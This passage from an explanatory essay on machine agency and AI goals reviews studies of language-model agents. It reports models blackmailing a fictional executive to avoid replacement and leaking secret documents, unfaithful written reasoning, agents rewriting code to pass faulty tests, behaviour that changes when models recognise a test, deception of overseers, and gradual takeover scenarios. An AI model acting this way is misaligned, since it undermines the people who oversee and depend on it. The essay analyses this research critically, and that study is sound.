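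He did not think attribution always works. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we learn nothing new from this because we already knew the lectern would stay.

Garfinkel's counsellor fails Dennett's test in a different way. If the students had tried to write down each answer before hearing it, they would have been right about half the time, whatever they believed about the counsellor's intentions. Their chance of getting at least eight out of ten right would have been 56 in 1,024, or about 5 per cent. The students could make their interpretations fit any answer after hearing it, so they could not use those interpretations to predict one.

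The test also applies to machines. The copier user who thought that the program had noticed her badly placed document would have made poor predictions, because the program had no way to notice it. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win will make much better ones, such as that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. Carlsmith used a similar standard for planning.

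When attributing a goal predicts behavior this well, the objection that the goal is only in the observer's mind has little force. A chess player who leaves the queen undefended, reasoning that the program doesn't really want anything, will lose the queen. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, warns against treating an AI system as if it were human and also against treating it as a "mere machine". The second mistake once led people to insist that computers could never draw beautiful pictures.

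Part of Suchman's point survives, which is that more than one purpose can fit the same record of behavior. Before anyone moved the cheese in the maze, the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the top right corner predicted the mouse's behavior equally well. Watching a thousand successful runs would not have helped an observer tell them apart. The copier's program had likewise attributed the wrong purpose to the woman who was loading her pages one at a time, because her actions fit more than one.

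An observer can reduce this problem by deliberately changing the circumstances, as Mini and colleagues did. But the predictions that worry people most are about circumstances nobody can safely arrange, such as a system's first real chance to take control. In those cases, a record of good or bad behaviour is compatible with several goals.

### Where a machine's agency comes from

In her later work *Human–Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman takes agency, at its simplest, to be the capacity for action, and studies how machines come to look as if they have it. Her interest shifted from the boundary between people and machines to who draws it, on what basis and with what results, and she stopped asking whether machines can do what people do.

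The copier was an early case of a machine being credited with work that its users would have to do. Xerox advertised it with a figure in a scientist's white coat and the assurance that the user only had to press the green button. Suchman argues that no improvement in the instructions would have made the copier self-explanatory, because someone always has to make sense of an unfamiliar machine.

She therefore recommends looking beyond the machine to the larger networks of people and equipment that produce it and keep it working. Treating any part of a network as separate involves what she calls a "cut". Cuts are unavoidable, but whoever makes one has some responsibility for it.

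For example, the passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, the company decides how much risk to accept when the car pulls out into traffic, engineers decide what to record as a failure, and a city decides which streets the car may use. If the taxi blocks an ambulance, someone who considers only the car will ask what went wrong in its software, while someone who also considers the company may find that it had too few staff to answer requests for help from the car.

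In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, Suchman (2023) applied this to the term "AI" itself. She asked how everyone came to take AI for granted as a thing, even while arguing about what it will do. She borrowed the phrase "hardening of the categories" from the philosopher of science Helen Verran, and argued that treating AI as a settled thing encourages further investment in the techniques called AI. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes her definition of these techniques as ones that extract statistical correlations from large datasets, and her charge that the term's "strategic vagueness" benefits the people promoting it.

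Her criticism applies to AI's critics as well as its promoters, since those who warn that "AI" will take over also treat it as one thing with intentions of its own. It usefully corrects sentences such as "AI has decided to cut jobs", which leave out the managers. It is less effective against a careful argument about power-seeking such as Carlsmith's, because his premises concern a particular system with particular abilities and would apply to that system whatever people called it.

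A wider view of agency also doesn't settle how much each part contributes. The passenger, the company and the car all affect where the taxi goes, but only the car chooses when to brake. Chai and Railton offer a way to describe such differences without deciding who is a real agent. They list seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, directing effort at goals, planning, learning and acting without outside control, and treat each as a matter of degree. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has some of these capacities to a small degree. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has somewhat more. They add in a footnote that an organised group of agents can also be an agent.

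### Harm without an agent at the centre

David Chapman, who had built Pengi with Agre, argues in *Better without AI* (2023) that taking "real" agency out of an AI disaster scenario doesn't seem to make the disaster less likely. He is replying to the many people who dismiss the danger because they think machines cannot have real goals. He calls agency a nebulous idea, and illustrates this by linking to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. A white blood cell has no intentions, but it is still dangerous to the bacterium it pursues.

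He also worries that people are deliberately giving machines more agency. He cites a 2021 report by an American commission on national security, which recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research. He reads the report as a plan to let weapons do much more by themselves. Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023), an audio version of another chapter, adds that people who look only for humanlike agents may overlook AI systems that cause similar harm in inhuman ways.

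In one of Chapman's scenarios, the systems that select what people see online learn to provoke political anger, because angry people keep reading. The anger leads to activism and eventually to a world war. None of the systems or people involved has war as a goal, and many of the actions that lead to it are taken by people who believe they are following their own convictions. The scenario is speculative, but it doesn't require a machine that plans a takeover or even represents one internally.

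A group of people and machines can also pursue an outcome in a stronger sense than this. AI Impacts gives the example of corporations, which it says are far more capable than any individual, seek power, and have goals we understand only vaguely. A company may have goals that no one in it holds. If its best salesman leaves, it hires another, and if a supplier fails, it finds a new one. Because it keeps returning to the same result after a disturbance, it has a goal in the same sense as the gun-aiming servomechanism.

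The same test helps identify such a system's goal. If a website banned political posts and its selection software switched to celebrity feuds that held people's attention just as long, then attention was the goal and political anger was a means. The war in Chapman's scenario would be a side effect. The system would not help diplomats prevent it, but if they succeeded, the system would not work to bring it about again.

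AI Impacts cites corporations as a reason for reassurance, because people have so far kept the problems corporations cause within bounds, partly because corporations are made of people. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* argues that every system with power over the future of life on Earth has so far relied on human components, but soon some may not. The essay considers this sufficient reason for concern, without assuming anything about goals or agency.

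*Where I'm at with AI risk* summarises a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about how people might gradually hand over control of the economy to efficient AI systems, while those who refuse are outcompeted. Suchman's approach to machines is well suited to noticing this process early, because she asks which people an arrangement depends on and what they do in it. An employee who learns that the company is poisoning a river can refuse to open the valve or can tell a newspaper, but if software opens the valve, the company no longer needs that employee's consent.

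## What language-model agents do with plans and goals

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, in a loop. Such agents now fix software, browse websites and handle email, and many write out a plan in ordinary words before they start. Researchers can compare the plan with what the agent does. They can also delete or rewrite the plan and rerun the task, which would not work with a person, who would remember the first attempt. Similar experiments can show whether an agent has steady goals and whether it will protect itself to reach them.

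### One bug fix

In the usual agent loop, an ordinary program sends the model its instructions and the task. The model writes a few sentences about what to do next, then a command, such as one that opens a file. The program runs the command, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. The plan is therefore in the model's context before every action, along with everything that has happened since, but nothing forces the model to follow the plan.

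In Clancey's terms, this plan is a symbol that the agent reads, like a line in a recipe, whereas a Plan in Miller, Galanter and Pribram's sense was a process inside the organism.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied a standard plan for repairing software, in which the agent finds the relevant code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, edits the code, and checks the edit with further tests. In one successful run, an agent using the model DeepSeek-R1 took nine steps.

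| Steps | What the agent did | What the plan settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened nanops.py, the file with the bug | To look for the code first, but not where |
| 2–3 | Wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug | To have such a test before editing, but not what to put in it |
| 4 | Edited the file | To fix the bug, but not how |
| 5–7 | Wrote and ran a more thorough test | To check the edit, but not how thoroughly |
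| 8–9 | Edited the file again to cover unusual cases and reran the test | Very little, since the plan lists one edit and then one check |

The plan came closest to being a program in steps 2 and 3, where the agent wrote a test before changing the code because the plan called for it, though the bug didn't require that order. In the other steps, the plan was a resource, and by step 8 the test results were a better guide than the plan.

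Text can also serve as an after-the-fact account. Some agents finish by summarising their changes for reviewers. A summary saying that the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix would be true of this run but would omit that the first fix missed some cases. Suchman thought people tidy up their own accounts in this way. The summary comes too late to affect the repair, but if it is still in the transcript when the agent starts a related task, it becomes a resource for that task.

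### What happens when the plan changes

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs by agents built on four models, using eight versions of the instructions. They scored how well each run followed the plan by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root:

- the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at all
- the share that it carried out in the right order
- the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of kinds of activity that were either in the plan or in the run

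An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without any tests has done two of the four phases, in order, and nothing extra. Its score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63.

When their instructions contained no plan, the agents followed patterns learned in training. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through all four phases in most runs. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code, edited it and stopped. All four models fixed fewer bugs than they had with the plan. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others, so the plan evidently helped even an agent that often departed from it. This fits Suchman's view of plans as resources better than the view of plans as programs, but it counts against her description of them as weak resources.

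The agents also did not follow some instructions. When the researchers moved the edit ahead of the bug-reproducing test in the instructions, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom wrote the test, often went straight to the edit, and its success rate hardly changed.

Following the plan was not always best. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test to reproduce the bug when the bug was easy and the bug report already had what it needed, and it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In several of these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing the code to pass it. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the fixes made without a plan came from memory, because the models may have seen these bugs during training.

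Deleting only the reproducing test from the plan did more harm than deleting the whole plan. This is weaker evidence that agents depend on plans than it appears, because much of the damage to DeepSeek-R1 came from 349 runs in which it wrote its commands in the wrong format. Repeating the plan every five steps is a cleaner test because it leaves the plan itself unchanged, and it improved the success of all four models. A plan near the top of a long transcript seems to lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate below it.

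People wrote the plans in those experiments, but in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote their own plans for web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. A run passed if the agent carried out every step it had declared, in order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12 per cent, for Gemma-4-26B on software repair, to 68 per cent, for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks. Agents followed long plans least often. On the household tasks, Gemma followed about 92 per cent of its shortest plans and none of its longest.

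An agent can act sensibly and still fail this check. If it plans to look for a mug in three cupboards and finds one in the first, it has no reason to open the others. But Oota and colleagues also found that agents did better when software made them follow the kind of plan they had chosen, for instance by splitting the task into subgoals and giving each to a separate worker. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair.

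Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts. The method that worked best on the household tasks carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the most promising run. A simulation allows this, but an agent acting in the world often cannot start again.

### Whether the written reasoning led to the action

An agent's explanation can fit what it did without giving the actual reason. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

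Another group at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Suchman had said that people confuse a standard way of describing an action with what produced it, and here researchers could see the difference by looking inside the model.

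The addition, however, involved no written working. When an agent writes down its next step and then reads it back, the text can affect what it does next. The agents' behaviour changed when Liu and colleagues deleted the plan, so a plan is more than an account written for the reviewers. Chen's results show that the text can still leave out something that mattered.

### Consistent choices

Since models' explanations are unreliable, some researchers study their choices instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

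They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average value the model assigns to an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value between occasions, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the time.

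The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

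The utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out when fitting them, so Suchman's warning about utility functions worked out after the fact is not enough to dismiss these results.

The contents of the rankings are less reliable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an online forum post, quotes Mazeika as saying that such ratios come much closer to one when models reason before answering. Rewording the question also weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities. A ranking that changes with the wording is unlikely to reflect a goal that the model carries from one situation to another.

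Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model has a single ranking at all. Suppose a model has three rankings and picks one at random for each question:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences form a cycle, although each individual ranking is consistent.

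Chawla and colleagues tested seven fairly small models on four kinds of question. In one, the model chooses which of two people a runaway car will kill. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all the tests, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the models' choices. Using several rankings often predicted new choices better than using one.

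Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking may reflect a different system of values that the model absorbed from the many people whose writing it was trained on. But some models also seemed to have several rankings when they compared the populations of American cities. Conflicting values would not explain that, so the method may partly be detecting different ways of guessing. The number of rankings may also depend on model size. Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models in the study, needed only one ranking for three of the four kinds of question, but about three for jokes.

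Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. They confirmed the earlier finding, as the models' rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

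The models could have done better, since judges preferred their writing 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers added a plea for real effort. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, so they did respond to some consequences. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or perhaps training makes a model do its best whatever is at stake. Either way, a coherent ranking is not enough to show that a model has a goal.

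### Keeping to a goal over a long task

An agent may also start with one goal and end up pursuing another. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its instructions almost perfectly for that long in the hardest setting. But every agent drifted to some extent, and drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period or its surroundings pushed it towards a competing goal.

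*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that trade shares for a fictional hedge fund, with instructions to maximise profit. Recent agents kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them transcripts in which weaker agents had begun to drift from it, the stronger agents often continued in the same direction.

One explanation, suggested by Garfinkel's documentary method, is that the agent reads the transcript as a record of its own conduct, finds a purpose in it and acts on that purpose, much as people in Johansson's experiment gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had not chosen. A simpler explanation is that language models learn to continue patterns. The two are hard to tell apart when the agent's memory of the task is text. In either case, the agent's past actions partly determine the goal it pursues next, even though its instructions have not changed.

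This gives some support to Suchman's claim that goals are not always fixed before action. Her claim was attractive, though, because people can be glad that their goals changed, as the woman who rents the garden flat is. Nobody, including the agent's owner, has that reason to be glad when a trading agent stops pursuing profit.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems that go wrong do so in a consistent direction. They used a standard way of splitting average error into two parts:

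error = bias² + variance

Three clocks can have the same average squared error, 100, for different reasons. The first is always 10 minutes fast, so all of its error is bias. The second is right on average but typically off by 10 minutes in either direction, so all of its error is variance. The third is 6 minutes fast on average and varies by about 8 minutes around that, so its error is 36 + 64, and 64 per cent of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this percentage error-incoherence.

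The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on questions about science, general knowledge, software repair and attitudes to safety, usually repeating each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest questions, where their errors were possibly less consistent. The paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

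A blogger called RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. It is a share of the errors, so it ignores how many there are. A clock that is out by a random fraction of a second scores 100 per cent, though nobody would call it incoherent. A very capable system could likewise score high while pursuing a goal with great success and making only a few scattered mistakes. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and that consistency of errors across samples would be a better description.

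*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between long reasoning and inconsistency. Because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. They found that the long attempts were less consistent, though about equally accurate. But a long argument can make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models.

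More fundamentally, scattered errors do not show that an agent lacks a steady goal. A student who wants to pass a physics exam but cannot do the last question may guess, and would guess differently on another day while still wanting to pass. The tests give evidence only that a model does not consistently aim at the wrong answer to questions of this kind.

They are also poorly suited to finding a system that hides its goal. RobertM complained that the paper assumes there are no such systems. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is right if researchers can measure that outcome, but a system that answers science questions correctly until it has a better opportunity to pursue its goal will produce no errors for them to analyse.

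He also argued that if a model's wrong goals differ from one run to the next, its copies are less likely to work together towards any of them. This would be reassuring about a slow takeover, but less so about single actions that cannot be undone. Averaging many answers to the same question removes most of the variation, as the researchers showed with o4-mini, but an agent can't do the same with actions it has already taken, such as sending emails.

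### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known tests of whether such agents protect themselves. Each of 16 models played an agent called Alex that handled a fictional company's email. Some versions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a new system and was having an affair.

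Most models threatened to expose the affair in at least some runs. Anthropic then removed either the goal or the threat. In the version without a threat, Alex could send secret documents to a rival company that claimed to share its goal. The table gives rates for six of the models, as percentages of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: conflicting goal only |
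|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

With neither a conflicting goal nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

These figures only partly support the argument about convergent means, in which survival is a means to a goal. In the replacement-only version, Alex had no special goal, and according to the emails, the new system had the same priorities and performed better. An agent that cared only about the work would have had no reason to resist. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 largely fit the argument, since they often blackmailed Kyle when the new system would oppose their goal and almost never did when it would not.

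Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. Some models wrote that they could not verify the new system's priorities, which would give them an instrumental reason to preserve themselves after all. Others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not separate the effects of a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, and thought all three contributed. Stories in which a threatened character fights back are also common in the text that models learn from, so a model could have picked up the behaviour without working out what its survival was for.

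The leaks are evidence that models will pursue a given goal against their employer's wishes, but not that they seek power. The emails guaranteed that Alex would stay in service, and leaking the documents would not have increased its influence in the company. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four pairs of opposites. The model leaked documents under every goal, at rates from 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84 per cent when its goal was individual autonomy. Very different goals thus led to the same means, but the scenario had been built to make that means available whatever the goal was.

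Anthropic reports that its researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They made the board unreachable, had colleagues try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and put the affair close to the other important facts. They also told the models to think about their next steps. A real employee in that position could call a lawyer or wait until Monday. The rates show what these models would do when they seemed to have no alternative, but they are little evidence of how often that would happen in an office. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests.

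The scenario included no instruction to commit blackmail, and a direct instruction against it did not eliminate it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. It also still leaked documents in 75 per cent of runs when told not to, compared with 96 per cent without that instruction.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, and ran this version 500 times. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of the roughly 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. The tests might therefore understate the danger. However, Anthropic did not assign the model to either belief, and the model may have been more likely to describe the situation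 as real in runs where it was already heading for blackmail. OpenAI also reports that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of such evaluations.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also found that the goals in GPT-5's prompt strongly influenced how often it deceived the people overseeing it. The argument about convergent means requires a single-minded agent, and a user or developer who writes "your only goal" into a prompt supplies much of that single-mindedness.

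Models' stated preferences are mixed evidence of what they would do without such a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. More capable models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, as the argument predicts for agents that want to keep their goals. They also tended to oppose gaining power by coercion more strongly. Preferences of this kind did not improve essay quality in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so neither preference reliably indicates how an agent would treat Kyle.
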